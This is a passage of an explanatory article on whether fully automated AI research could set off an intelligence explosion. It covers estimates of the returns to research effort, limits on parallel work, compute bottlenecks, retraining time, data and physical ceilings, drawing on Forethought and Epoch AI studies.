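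The example also shows that full automation is more a convenient marker than an exact condition. If research goes nine times faster, two years of work take under three months. If AI progress kept pace with the research, that would already meet Chan and colleagues' definition of an explosion, even with people still doing a tenth of the tasks. The explosion would start earlier if tasks were easier to substitute for one another, and later or never if computing power were scarce.

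The two views conflict over what follows full automation. In Ord's sequence, it ends the rise in the growth rate, whereas in the argument from a workforce of copies, AI research can then keep accelerating without people because every improvement adds to the workforce that finds the next one.

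## Whether progress speeds up after full automation

The jump in research labour at full automation happens only once. For progress to keep accelerating afterwards, each improvement must make the next one come sooner. That happens only if, as software improves, the AI workforce grows faster than the work needed for the next improvement.

Forethought illustrates this with a toy model in which one AI researcher runs on a fixed stock of chips and writes one paper a month. Two papers contain enough ideas to double the software's efficiency, so the same chips can then run two researchers. If the next doubling takes six papers and the one after that eighteen, the three doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 months, and progress slows. If the second doubling takes only three papers and the third four and a half, the times are 2, 1.5 and about 1.1 months, and progress speeds up. New ideas get harder to find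 in both cases, but the workforce doubles each time, so progress speeds up if the work needed for each doubling grows by less than a factor of two.

### The condition for acceleration

Let S be software efficiency, measured by how many AI researchers a given stock of chips can run. Let E be cumulative research effort, meaning all the work that anyone has put into AI software so far. The model assumes that, in suitable units,

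S = E^r.

The exponent r is called the returns to research effort. Doubling cumulative effort E multiplies software efficiency S by 2^r, so r is the number of times efficiency doubles each time effort doubles.

To double S, researchers must multiply E by 2^(1/r). The next doubling multiplies E by the same factor, but E is already 2^(1/r) times higher when it starts, so it takes 2^(1/r) times as much new work as the doubling before. That is 1.59 times as much for r = 1.5, twice as much for r = 1, and 2.69 times as much for r = 0.7.

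So far it makes no difference who does the research. Full automation adds a second assumption, that the effort going into research each month is proportional to S, because the researchers now run on the software they are improving. Each doubling of S then doubles the workforce. Since the work grows by a factor of 2^(1/r) and the workforce by a factor of 2, each doubling takes

2^(1/r) / 2 = 2^(1/r − 1)

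times as long as the one before. This factor is less than 1, and progress accelerates, exactly when r is greater than 1. The table assumes that the first doubling takes four months.

| r | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Second doubling | Fourth doubling | Tenth doubling | First ten doublings together |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.79 times | 3.2 months | 2 months | 2 weeks | 17.5 months |
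| 1 | the same | 4 months | 4 months | 4 months | 40 months |
| 0.7 | 1.35 times | 5.4 months | 9.8 months | 58 months | 18 years |

Ten doublings make software about a thousand times more efficient. They take a year and a half if r is 1.5 and most of two decades if r is 0.7, even though both cases start at the same pace.

In the first row, the doubling time halves every three doublings. The first three doublings take 9.7 months, the next three 4.8 and the next three 2.4. However many doublings follow, the total never exceeds 19.4 months, so mathematically the software becomes infinitely efficient at that point.

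Ord doubts that anyone in the field believes this would literally happen. He takes such a date to mean that something outside the model must take over before then. One candidate is the limit to what a fixed stock of chips can do. Forethought points out that r must fall as software approaches this limit and reach zero there, because more research can no longer improve the software.

A model that fails at the end can still be accurate before then. In the example, software is already 4,096 times more efficient about five weeks before the impossible date. So a curve of this kind might fit for only a year or two and still cover an enormous range of ability.

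Nobody knows how large that range is. Davidson and Houlden (2025) assume in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* that software could become between a million and ten quadrillion times more efficient after full automation, which is 20 to 53 doublings. They also assume a 60% chance that progress accelerates at all, and an initial jump in pace of between 2 and 32 times. Their simulation gives about a 60% chance that at least three years of AI progress fit into one year, and about a 20% chance that at least ten years do. These results are only as reliable as the assumptions, which are Davidson and Houlden's own judgements.

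Progress can also be fast for a while if r is below 1. In an example from Forethought, r is 0.7 and the jump in labour has cut the first doubling to one month. The next four doublings take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, so software improves about thirtyfold in ten months before progress slows markedly. Forethought very roughly equates this to a year of recent growth in the capacity of the best AI systems, including growth from more and better chips, but starting from systems that can already do all of AI research.

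### Estimating r from past research

S = E^r holds whether people or AIs do the research, so analysts can estimate r from work that people have already done. If efficiency doubles every eight months while cumulative effort doubles every twelve, r is 1.5. Efficiency and cumulative effort are both hard to measure.

Forethought's March 2025 report on ASARA, by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, begins with estimates of how fast AI efficiency has improved. Between 2012 and 2019, the computing power needed to train an image-recognition system to a fixed standard fell 44-fold, so efficiency doubled about every 16 months. Epoch AI estimated that the training efficiency of language models doubled about every 8 months from 2012 to 2023, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 14 months. The cost of running language models of equal performance has halved about every 3.6 months since late 2021, though some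 of that drop came from cheaper hardware and lower profit margins. Eth and Davidson settle on a doubling time of six months for efficiency in both training and running models.

For r itself, they rely mainly on Epoch AI's analyses, which measure effort in computer vision by the number of researchers in the field. The last row of the table is their own rougher calculation, which compares a typical 28% yearly gain in the efficiency of algorithms with growth of about 7% a year in American programming jobs and computer science degrees.

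| Field | Central estimate of r | Length of each doubling compared with the last, after full automation |
|---|---|---|
| Chess programs | 0.8 | 1.19 times |
| Linear programming | 1.1 | 0.94 times |
| Computer vision | 1.4 | 0.82 times |
| Reinforcement learning (use of training data) | 1.6 | 0.77 times |
| Solvers for logic problems | 3.5 | 0.61 times |
| Algorithms in general | about 4 | 0.59 times |

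Eth and Davidson give most weight to computer vision, where the 5th to 95th percentile range for r is 0.8 to 2.4. They raise this to a best guess of 1 to 4 for two reasons. Improvements made after the main training run multiply the gains from better training, which might increase r by up to a factor of two. New abilities that efficiency figures don't measure might increase it by up to another factor of two. But the data come from years when computing power was growing quickly, and holding it fixed lowers the guess to between 0.5 and 2.

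At one end of that final range, each doubling takes twice as long as the one before, and at the other end 0.7 times as long. The corrections are also as large as the effect being estimated, and rest more on judgement than on measurement. Eth and Davidson call an explosion on fixed hardware "at least decently likely" if people do not act to prevent it, which is about as strong a claim as the range supports.

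Ho and Whitfill (2025), two researchers at Epoch AI, have since made new estimates in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, which argues that the existing evidence is poor. They study computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models. They measure effort by the number of papers in each field, using the OpenAlex database. For efficiency they have only an average growth rate in each field, not a year-by-year record, so they use Bayesian inference. This method starts from a wide range of possible values for the model's parameters and gives more weight to those that fit the observed trend.

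The central estimates of r lie between 1.2 and 1.9, and the highest is for language models. The 90% credible interval for language models is 1.07 to 3.21, which means r has a 90% probability of falling in that range if the statistical model is right. The intervals for the other two fields are 0.73 to 2.09 and 0.38 to 2.71. If r were 0.38, the lowest value in these ranges, each doubling would take about three times as long as the last.

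Ho and Whitfill also measure effort by OpenAI's inputs from 2022 to 2025. Staff numbers grew about 2.3-fold a year and spending on computing power about 3.7-fold, while the efficiency of language models grew threefold. Weighting computing power at two thirds and staff at one third, roughly their shares of research spending, gives an r of about 0.96. That is close to the value of 1 that Cunningham and colleagues calculated from similar data, and below all the central estimates from counting papers. The choice of effort measure alone can therefore move r across the threshold, even before allowing for a fixed supply of computing power. On a standard assumption, that limit would cut all of these estimates by two thirds.

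Both measures of effort leave out some relevant research, because research in one place helps research elsewhere. Language models use residual connections, for example, which came largely from computer vision, so a count of papers on language omits some of the work behind them. OpenAI's budget likewise omits the academic research that its staff draw on. If the missing research grew more slowly than the research Ho and Whitfill counted, as seems likely for universities, the true r is higher than their estimates.

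Chess is the only field in the table with a central estimate below 1, which is awkward for the optimists because its data on progress are much better than other fields'. Ho and Whitfill note that the ratings of chess programs provide a continuous record. Forethought reasonably considers chess less relevant to today's AI than image recognition, but chess has the clearer record of progress.

### How fast the acceleration would be

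Chan and colleagues turn the paper-count estimates into a timetable. They use an equation that is common in growth economics,

dS/dt = S^(1−β) × L^λ,

where dS/dt is the rate at which software improves and L is the current research workforce. The exponent β measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find. The exponent λ measures how much a larger workforce helps, and is below 1 if researchers duplicate one another's work. The returns to research effort are r = λ/β. When L grows in proportion to S, each doubling takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the last, which is the earlier formula if λ is 1.

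Averaged over the three fields, Ho and Whitfill's central estimates are 1.40 for λ and 1.01 for β, so each doubling takes 76% as long as the one before. Chan and colleagues assume that the first doubling takes 4.5 months, a recent estimate for training efficiency. Progress becomes ten times faster after 8.5 doublings, which they round up to nine, and nine doublings take 17 months. A year's progress at today's pace would then take about five weeks.

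The 17-month estimate assumes a λ of 1.40, which is hard to believe because it means that doubling the number of researchers would make progress 2.6 times faster. Ho and Whitfill call a λ above 1 unrealistic. They say that the data cannot determine the two exponents separately, and they hope that the ratio r is more reliable. If r stays at 1.39 but λ is 1, the tenfold acceleration takes 23 months instead of 17. If λ is 0.5, which means a good deal of duplicated work, it takes 44 months and requires 24 doublings of efficiency, a gain of about 17 million times. Forecasters who agree on r, which determines whether progress accelerates, can therefore still differ by years on how long the acceleration takes.

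The calculation is also conservative because it starts from today's pace and leaves out the jump in labour at full automation. If the first doubling took one or two months, as Forethought guesses, the same tenfold rise would take four to eight months.

Another problem is that existing estimates of r use training efficiency, while the number of copies that can run depends on how efficiently the software runs. Chan and colleagues say it is unclear how gains in training efficiency translate into more researchers. Ord says a model of this kind describes a "labour explosion" more than an intelligence explosion, because its AI systems become more numerous without becoming cleverer. He considers it something of a lower bound, since developers could also make the systems more intelligent whenever that helped more. Ho and Whitfill are less sure whether accounting for intelligence would raise or lower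 r. It could raise r if greater intelligence helps research far more than extra copies do, but it could lower r if intelligence has grown much more slowly than efficiency.

### Ideas that get harder to find

Chan and colleagues cite *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020) as evidence that steady progress takes ever more researchers. In it, Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb study fields such as computer hardware, agriculture and drug development. The same pattern appears in whole economies. According to *Second wave endogenous growth models and automation*, Jones pointed out in 1995 that the number of researchers had grown enormously over the past century, but economic growth had not sped up. If AI research follows this pattern, extra AI researchers might only keep progress at its old pace.

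The model already accounts for falling research productivity. At r = 1.5, each doubling of efficiency needs 59% more work than the one before, but progress still accelerates because the workforce has grown by 100%. The workforce did not grow this way in the fields that Bloom and colleagues studied. For example, a better crop variety does not double the number of plant breeders. Falling research productivity prevents acceleration only if the work needed for each doubling grows faster than the workforce, which depends on the size of r.

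Computer hardware shows that progress in a field can get steadily harder while r remains far above 1. Forethought cites an earlier estimate by Davidson that the cost of computing power halved about seven times for each doubling of cumulative research spending, or five times for AI chips between 2006 and 2022. Both figures may be too high, and they are not directly comparable with the software estimates, because research spending buys equipment as well as labour.

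The objection is stronger as a claim about the future. Even if r was 1.4 in the past, it may have fallen to 1 or below by the time AI does all the research, because developers will have used up many of the easier ideas. Forethought therefore thinks an explosion is more likely if full automation comes soon. It also sees no reason why the limit to software should lie just above the first systems that can do AI research. Humans were only the first species on Earth able to do science, and developers will probably train those first systems with far more computation than a human brain performs by adulthood. These points suggest that there is room for improvement, but they don't show how hard the improvements will be to find.

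In *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad argues more generally that the idea of AI quickly becoming orders of magnitude more intelligent than people rests on implausible assumptions about sustained growth. Runaway processes in nature and the economy do usually run into limits, and a few years of data on algorithms are weak evidence that runaway AI progress would continue for long.

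Some versions of the hypothesis need more continued growth than others. Chan and colleagues' definition requires only that years of progress happen in months. With r at 1.5 and λ at 1, progress becomes ten times faster after about ten doublings, so r has to stay above 1 while efficiency improves a thousandfold. Forethought considers a burst of about that size fairly plausible. The claim that the explosion will continue until an AI vastly outclasses every human expert may need r to stay above 1 for much longer, and Thorstad's doubts carry more weight against it.

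Some of the apparent evidence for slowing growth comes from the choice of scale. Ord gives the example of papers that describe chess programs as improving only linearly. The usual measure of chess strength, the Elo rating, is the logarithm of a more basic measure, which gives the odds of one player beating another. On the more basic measure, the programs have improved exponentially.

### Limits on working in parallel

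The equation with λ allows for duplicated work, but it still assumes that each doubling of the workforce speeds up progress by the same proportion, however large the workforce already is. This implies that enough researchers could improve software a thousandfold within hours. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, argues that this cannot be right. No number of today's engineers with today's tools could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to find possible improvements, install them and test them, probably several times over.

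Trammell, head of economics at Epoch AI, adds what he calls parallelization technology, meaning whatever lets researchers divide up work, do the parts at the same time and combine the results. Examples would include an accurate simulator of the factory, which would let engineers test many changes at once, and software that coordinates teams of AI systems. Effective research effort depends on whichever is scarcer, the researchers or this technology. He thinks researchers were usually scarcer in the past. Full automation could reverse that by multiplying the researchers within months.

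The consequences depend on how fast the technology improves. With r = 1.5 and λ = 1 again, each doubling of software needs 1.59 times as much work as the last. Suppose the workforce has already outgrown the number of researchers who can usefully work together. If that number also doubles with each doubling of software, each doubling takes 0.79 times as long as the last, as in the original result. If it rises only 1.8-fold, each doubling takes 0.88 times as long, so the explosion is slower. If it rises 1.59-fold, progress continues at a constant rate, and if it rises less than that, progress slows down. An explosion on fixed inputs still requires an r above 1, but it also requires the number of researchers who can usefully work together to rise fast enough.

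Sequential steps and the need for coordination limit parallel work in AI research. Experiments and training runs contain steps that must wait for earlier ones, and more chips allow more experiments at once without shortening any of them. A million AI researchers would also have to avoid repeating one another's plans, learn from one another's results and spread out over the promising directions.

AI researchers may be much easier to coordinate than people. Trammell notes that a new copy can start with everything the existing copies know, without years of education. He expects this to bring a large jump in how many researchers can usefully work together, though such a jump doesn't imply continued growth. But copies of one system tend to share biases, and he suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than an Einstein and a Bohr. Developers might eventually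 make the copies more varied than any human team. Better judgement in each copy would also speed up research without adding researchers.

Trammell still thinks automation will probably produce a technological explosion, and claims only that the usual evidence is incomplete. Hardly anyone has studied how quickly parallelization technology improves. He proposes giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same research problem, such as training a small language model more efficiently, and measuring how much they achieve in a fixed time. The experiment would show how large a group can get before the extra agents begin to duplicate work, and how much that size increases with better coordination tools.

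### The shape of the growth

In the simple model, progress can only slow down, continue at a constant percentage rate, or go to infinity at a definite date. Ord shows that this restriction comes from the equation economists happen to use. Growth can stay faster than exponential forever without reaching infinity. If a measure of ability rose by 10% one month, 20% the next, then 30%, and so on, its growth rate would increase without limit, but the measure would be finite at every future date.

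Such growth seems unusual in models where improvement is continuous, but it is normal in models where AI improves in separate rounds. If each round takes at least a week, only a finite number can happen before any given date. Each adds a finite amount, so ability cannot become infinite by then, however large the gains. Ability can reach infinity in a finite period only if the generation time, the length of a round, shrinks towards zero fast enough for infinitely many rounds to fit into that period. This happens if each round is half as long as the last, as in Solomonoff's speed explosion, but not if rounds last 1, ½, ⅓ and ¼ of a year, and so on, because their total length grows without limit. If the rounds shrink fast enough, even small gains suffice, as long as ability keeps growing without bound.

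Ord thinks it very unlikely that generation times can approach zero. Some loops are short, as when an AI system rewrites the program that calls it, but these improve only a small part of what makes AI good at research, and the gains would soon run out. In the example with r = 1.5, the seventh doubling takes one month. If each round of improvement doubled efficiency and took at least a month, growth would settle at one doubling a month. This is constant exponential growth, as in Ord's sequence where acceleration ends soon after full automation, but at a rate of about 4,000-fold a year.

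Once rounds stop getting shorter, growth settles at a constant rate only if each round brings the same proportional gain. With r above 1 and a growing workforce, later rounds could each bring more than one doubling, and progress would then keep accelerating. Ord's own mathematics allows for this. A minimum generation time therefore rules out the infinity in the simple model, but not continued acceleration after full automation.

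His results also limit what any estimate of r can show. Whether growth heads for infinity depends on the entire future relationship between ability and the rate of improvement, and measurements over a few years cover only a small part of it. Returns could be weak for a while and then strengthen, or the reverse. Ord treats a measured value above the threshold as limited evidence for an explosion, because small differences near the threshold lead to very different futures and the available measurements are rough. Most of the estimates of r are near the threshold, with central values from 0.8 to 1.9 and wide intervals around them. He suggests also tracking whether the returns are rising or falling and how far generation times can shrink, and possibly requiring the leading laboratories to report their generation times.

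## Whether compute, training time or data would stop the acceleration

The simple model of accelerating progress includes researchers but not their equipment. AI researchers mostly find out what works by running experiments, which take computing power, and full automation adds no chips. A sceptic can therefore accept that AI will do all the research and that r will be above 1, and still expect no explosion. A million automated researchers would soon design experiments faster than the laboratory could run them. They could get more out of each experiment, but only up to a point. After that, the supply of chips would limit the rate of progress. If that supply were fixed, progress would slow down, because each new idea takes more experiments to find than the last.

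### Labour in place of compute

The strength of this objection depends on how well extra labour can make up for a shortage of compute. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, written σ. σ is the percentage by which a cost-minimising laboratory raises its compute per researcher when wages rise by 1% relative to the price of compute. Labour and compute are substitutes if σ is above 1 and complements if it is below 1.

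A standard formula turns σ into a prediction. With K for compute, L for labour and equal weight on each,

research effort = (½K^((σ−1)/σ) + ½L^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1)).

Suppose both inputs start at 1, and labour then rises a hundredfold while compute stays fixed. If σ is 2, the exponent inside the brackets is ½, and effort becomes (½ + ½ × 10)², or about 30. If σ is 0.5, the exponent is −1, and effort becomes 1 / (½ + ½ × 0.01), or 1.98.

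| Elasticity σ | Effort with 100 times the labour | Effort with 10,000 times the labour | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (substitutes) | 30 | 2,550 | none |
| 1 (Cobb–Douglas) | 10 | 100 | none |
| 0.83 | 6 | 15 | 32 |
| 0.7 | 3.7 | 4.8 | 5 |
| 0.5 (strong complements) | 1.98 | 2 | 2 |

The last row applies Amdahl's law again, as for a half-automated project, but with compute instead of people as the part that cannot speed up.

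Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, derive the conditions for an explosion on fixed hardware. If σ is above 1, an r above 1 is enough. If σ is exactly 1, r multiplied by labour's weight in the formula must exceed 1, so a weight of one third requires an r above 3. If σ is below 1, extra labour eventually adds nothing, and an explosion is possible only if ideas get easier to find as software improves. In that case, a constant number of human researchers could also cause one, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible.

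Sceptics at first had no estimate of σ for AI research, so they borrowed one from other industries. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Tom Davidson, reconstructs their calculation. Epoch AI had cited an estimate of 0.7 for labour and capital in American manufacturing. If AI research were like manufacturing, an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers could make software progress only about five times faster (Davidson gets six because he rounds differently). The economic estimates of σ that he knows of range from about 0.45 to 0.87, which puts the ceiling between about 2 and 100 times today's pace.

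### What four laboratories bought

Whitfill and Wu made the first estimate of σ for AI research. Their data cover DeepMind from 2014, OpenAI from 2016, Anthropic from 2022 and DeepSeek from 2023, all up to 2024. There are 27 observations, each for one company in one year. They collected headcounts, wages, chip rental prices and the compute that went into each company's models. Compute became far cheaper relative to staff over that decade, and σ measures how strongly the laboratories responded by using more compute per employee.

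In the first specification, research combines staff with raw computing power. The estimated elasticity of substitution between them, σ, is 2.58 (standard error 0.34), so the two are strong substitutes and compute would not block an explosion.

The second specification replaces computing power with the number of *near-frontier experiments*, meaning experiments about as large as the company's main training runs. Whitfill and Wu calculate this number by dividing research compute by training compute. If a laboratory's research compute and training compute both grow tenfold, it can run no more near-frontier experiments than before. If researchers can learn as much from experiments a thousandth of the size, the number is a thousand times higher but still does not grow. The estimate of σ in this specification is −0.10. A negative σ is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable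 from zero. If σ is zero, adding researchers without adding near-frontier experiments would contribute nothing.

Both results come from the same history, in which staff's share of research spending fell as computing power got cheaper. If research depends on raw compute, the laboratories shifted money towards the input that had become cheaper, as firms do with substitutes. But training runs grew so fast that the price of a near-frontier experiment rose faster than wages. If research depends on running those experiments, the laboratories spent a growing share of their money on an input that was getting more expensive, which suggests that they could not do without it.

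Whether compute would stop the acceleration depends on whether useful experiments have to grow along with frontier training runs. If they do, more efficient algorithms would not remove the limit. Chan and colleagues point out that, in this analysis, such algorithms reduce the compute needed for experiments and for frontier training in the same proportion. The laboratory can then train a more capable model with the same compute, and an experiment at the new frontier needs as much compute as one did at the old frontier.

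Researchers can already predict some results of large training runs from very small ones, and Chan and colleagues think more research could plausibly improve those predictions. But they also note that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, improves large training runs much more than small ones, so a laboratory that tested it only on small models would have undervalued it. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that algorithms for the main training run have become 1.5 times more efficient each year at small scale and 2.5 times at frontier scale. If that is right, small experiments miss a good part of the progress.

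Whitfill and Wu's data cannot settle the matter, mainly because they had no figures for research compute. They took a press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training compute in 2024, and applied that ratio to every company and year. Cunningham and colleagues cite a very different estimate for the same company and year, that experiments took 90% of R&D compute and final training runs 10%. Using the wrong ratio would not by itself change the estimate of σ, since it would multiply every observation by the same number. But if the true ratio changed over the decade, both results would be biased, especially the second, because assuming a constant ratio means that the number of near-frontier experiments never changes in the data. Whitfill and Wu concede that this estimate could be badly wrong.

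The first estimate is also uncertain. If raw compute were the right measure, adding training compute to the regression should not have changed σ, but σ fell from 2.58 to −0.10. With only the data from 2020 onwards, σ is 1.49 with a standard error of 0.67, too imprecise to rule out a value below 1. Another way of calculating the price of compute gives 0.89, which Whitfill and Wu describe as qualitatively similar, although it is below the threshold of 1.

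Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive. The question was still open in October 2026, when *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* left a full account of compute's roles in AI research to future work.

### Davidson's reply

Davidson, writing before Whitfill and Wu's study, argued mainly against using estimates of σ from manufacturing. Those estimates come from settings in which the ratio of labour to capital varied by about a factor of two, while an explosion would raise it by several orders of magnitude. They also measure effects over only a year or so. Over longer periods, firms reorganise production around whatever has become abundant, and a σ of 1 fits long-run growth well. AI systems that think fast might reorganise their research in days or weeks. The estimates also measure the effect of adding more workers, whereas an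 explosion would bring smarter and faster ones too. Davidson cites a survey in which eight AI researchers guessed how much faster progress would be if every researcher at a company were as good as its best one, and the median answer was six times.

Davidson also thinks the implied ceilings are too low. Abundant labour could design better experiments, run them at smaller scale, stop the hopeless ones early and optimise every program in the laboratory. After discussing these possibilities with AI researchers, he considers a ceiling below 10 times today's pace implausible and one below 30 times doubtful, which puts σ between about 0.83 and 1. He adds that only one route to better AI has to avoid the bottleneck. If architecture research needs huge experiments, a laboratory can instead work on software that helps existing models use tools, or on training data that the models produce.

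His remaining argument concerns near-frontier experiments. In the ten years before he wrote, training runs grew much faster than the world's supply of AI chips, so the number of such experiments the world could run fell. If they were a real bottleneck, he argues, algorithmic progress should have slowed, and it did not. This is a good objection to the claim that near-frontier experiments have always limited progress, but a weaker one to the claim that they would do so after full automation. When two inputs are strong complements, the scarcer one limits progress. Up to 2025 the scarcer input may have been skilled people, in which case losing some experiments would not have slowed the laboratories much.

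Laboratories could test some of these arguments. A laboratory could check how small an experiment would have revealed each of its past discoveries. It could also give similar research teams different amounts of compute, and Whitfill and Wu hope to run randomised trials of this general kind. Cunningham and colleagues ask companies to publish what they spend on experiments in each area and how that changes over time. Past data can't test the arguments about extrapolation, faster thinking or the maximum speed, because no laboratory has had a thousand times more research labour on the same chips. Davidson and his critics both rely on judgement on those points.

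Davidson concludes that compute would probably not hold back an explosion in its early stages, because all values of σ between 0.83 and 1 give a similar pace until labour has grown about 100,000-fold. "Similar" is generous, because the results differ well before that point. With 1,000 times the labour, the formula gives 10 times the original pace if σ is 0.83 and 32 times if it is 1, so the bottleneck already removes about two thirds of the gain.

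Continued acceleration is also harder to achieve than a high speed. At a σ of 0.83, a 1% rise in labour at first raises research effort by 0.5%, but by only 0.2% once labour has grown a thousandfold. Forethought's central estimate is that each doubling of cognitive input brings 1.2 doublings of software. If that figure is right for a σ of 1, the corresponding figure after the thousandfold growth in labour is about 0.5, well below the threshold. Research would jump to ten times its old pace on the day of full automation and then gradually slow. For research to keep accelerating, better software would have to supply more useful experiments as well as more researchers, which again depends on how large those experiments must be.

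Davidson gives a 10–40% chance that effective training compute grows at least 100,000-fold within a year on fixed hardware, despite compute bottlenecks. Effective training compute has recently grown about tenfold a year, so this would be five years of progress in one. That is a stricter test than "years into months" requires.

If compute stops the software loop, the two hardware loops could still cause an intelligence explosion. Forethought's very rough estimates of the chance that progress accelerates are 50% for software alone, 75% once AI also does chip research, and 90% once AI and robots also build the chips. These estimates leave aside regulation and other human obstacles.

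### The time a training run takes

Even with plenty of chips, a laboratory has to train a new model to get the full benefit of a better training algorithm, and training a leading model takes about three months. Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) estimates the delay in two ways.

Forethought's best guess is that, without retraining, software has to double about five times before the pace of research doubles, which corresponds to an r of 1.25 in the simple model. To double the pace of the whole loop, the laboratory must also halve the length of its training runs. It can do this by using one doubling of efficiency to train an equally capable model with half the computation, instead of a more capable one with the same amount. The loop then needs six doublings instead of five, so the acceleration takes about 20% longer.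 In an extreme case where one doubling would have been enough without retraining, the loop needs two.

The second is a small simulation that begins at full automation, with software already doubling about once a month, and runs until the equations make the software infinitely efficient. The table shows how many months that takes.

| Doublings of software before the pace of research doubles | Without retraining | With retraining, first run 100 days | With retraining, first run 30 days |
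|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 8 | 27 | 16 |
| 3 | 5 | 16 | 10 |
| 1.5 | 1.3 | 4.6 | 3.2 |

In the simulation, retraining makes the explosion two to three and a half times longer, compared with a fifth longer in the arithmetic. The arithmetic assumes that training runs get shorter gradually as automation advances, so they are already short by the time software doubles every month. In the simulation, automation arrives suddenly, while runs are still long. The versions with retraining also give half of their compute to training, so part of the difference comes from having less compute for research.

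Progress does not decelerate in either calculation. Forethought concludes that an intelligence explosion is unlikely to finish in less than ten months if training runs still take three months when it starts.

Ten months is still fast, and progress could speed up a lot even if training runs never got shorter. Leading models now come out one to two years apart. If automated research took no time and every generation needed a three-month training run, there would be four generations a year. If each brought the usual improvement, that would be four to eight years of progress in one year.

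Developers can also improve a model after its main training run, such as by training it further on particular skills or giving it better tools. Forethought cites an Epoch AI estimate that selected improvements of this kind help a model as much as 5 to 30 times more training compute would, and developers could apply and test some of them within a day. Forethought therefore considers it conceivable that effective compute could double every day, about a hundred times the recent pace. But such improvements run out, and the length of training runs would then limit the pace again. Chan and colleagues say there is no direct evidence of how much slow processes would hold back progress, and that it is unclear how much these workarounds can help.

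### Data and checkable results

AI systems also need data to learn from, and past systems learned mostly from internet text and examples written by experts. Chan and colleagues cite an estimate that the supply of internet data is growing too slowly to support even the present pace of progress after 2028. Experts may also struggle to write useful examples for a system that is better than they are.

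In mathematics and programming, developers have partly replaced both sources. The model attempts a problem, a program checks the answer, and training reinforces whatever led to a correct one. This works wherever checking is quick and reliable, as it is in much of AI research but not in most of biology.

If testing a change to a training program takes an hour and testing a drug in mice takes three months, one computer can run 8,760 program tests in a year, one after another, while one group of mice allows only four drug tests. A laboratory can run more drug tests at once by keeping more mice, and a cleverer AI system can choose better tests, but each test still takes three months.

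Some AI research is also slow to check, which makes the contrast less sharp. Results come quickly for changes that need little compute to test, but a new architecture may show its value only in a large training run, so the dispute over near-frontier experiments applies here too.

The more important consequence for the explosion hypothesis is that progress might accelerate in some abilities but not others. Cunningham and colleagues separate "narrow" capabilities, which help find better algorithms, from "broad" ones, which matter to the rest of the economy. Only the narrow capabilities are part of the feedback loop. Whether the broad ones also accelerate depends on how much each gain in algorithmic efficiency still improves them.

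In the earlier invented example, a 1% rise in efficiency increases the flow of new improvements by 1.2%, so efficiency accelerates. Broad capabilities accelerate too if they keep responding to efficiency as strongly as before. But if that response weakens by 0.3% for each 1% rise in efficiency, because the data these capabilities need have become scarce, the figure for broad capabilities is 1.2 − 0.3 = 0.9. Because this is below 1, growth in the abilities that people outside the laboratory would notice slows down, even as the laboratory's algorithms improve faster and faster.

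Cunningham and colleagues find this plausible because computers already beat people at many well-defined optimisation problems without being good at much else. They add that "narrow" could still include much of mathematics and programming, and that progress there might eventually extend to work that is harder to check. Better algorithms may also need less data. They cite an argument that most past algorithmic progress had the same effect as adding data, which suggests that an automated laboratory could partly make up for a data shortage by improving its algorithms.

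They see no sign so far in the Epoch Capabilities Index that efficiency has begun to add less to general ability. But benchmarks favour tasks with checkable answers, so the index could keep rising steadily while progress slowed in medicine or management. An explosion could therefore produce an AI system that is far better than any AI researcher at AI research but no better than an ordinary biologist at biology.

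### The ceiling on software

Even with enough experiments, short training runs and plenty of data, software on a fixed stock of chips would eventually reach a physical limit. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025) estimates that software could become about a trillion times more efficient before reaching it, a gain of 12 orders of magnitude, with a range from 9 to 15.

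The estimate starts from the roughly 10²⁴ computations that a human brain performs while a person learns everything they know. Forethought assumes that training the first AI as good as top human experts will take about 10²⁹ computations, which is what training would take if it grew from GPT-4 by the same factor as it did from GPT-2 to GPT-4. If a computation in such a system is as useful as one in a brain, training could become 100,000 times more efficient before it matched human learning.

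Forethought adds another four to ten orders of magnitude because the brain is unlikely to be the best possible learner. People spend little of their lives in concentrated study, and much of what they learn from is of poor quality. Evolution found the brain's methods by blind search and had to build them out of living cells. These are reasons to expect that AI could learn more efficiently than people, but they don't show how much more, so the range of four to ten is a guess. The five orders of magnitude below the human level are uncertain too, and would shrink to three if the first system able to automate AI research took only 10²⁷ computations to train.

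Even so, the ceiling is probably too high to prevent an explosion from starting. Nine orders of magnitude are about 30 doublings of efficiency, and if r is 1.5, progress becomes ten times faster after only about 10.

Hardware also has limits. Forethought estimates that chips could become about 200 times more energy-efficient within the current technology, and about a million times more efficient before they reach Landauer's limit, the least energy that physics allows for erasing a bit of information. Solar power collected on Earth could run perhaps 100,000 times more chips than today. Together, the million-fold efficiency gain and the extra power make up about 11 of the 23 orders of magnitude that Forethought thinks possible without leaving the planet, and software accounts for the remaining half or so.

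Forethought equates the gain from software to about four jumps in ability as large as the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4. That conversion assumes that ability would keep rising with effective compute at the recent rate over a trillionfold range, far beyond anything developers have observed.

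## How close AI research is to full automation

In late 2026, people still did essential parts of the research at OpenAI and Anthropic. Both companies have published figures on how much of their research AI does. There are four kinds of figures, and some are much better evidence than others of how close AI research is to full automation.

The share of code that AI writes is the weakest evidence, because a laboratory could automate all its coding and still depend on people to decide what to build. The share of research that AI leads is better evidence, though it depends on what the company counts as leading. The best evidence is how often AI finishes real research tasks without help, since full automation means it can do this for every task. The overall pace of progress shows the effect of automation so far, but not how much work is left to automate. Research could go twice as fast while people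 still did about half of it, according to the formula for partial automation.

### Code

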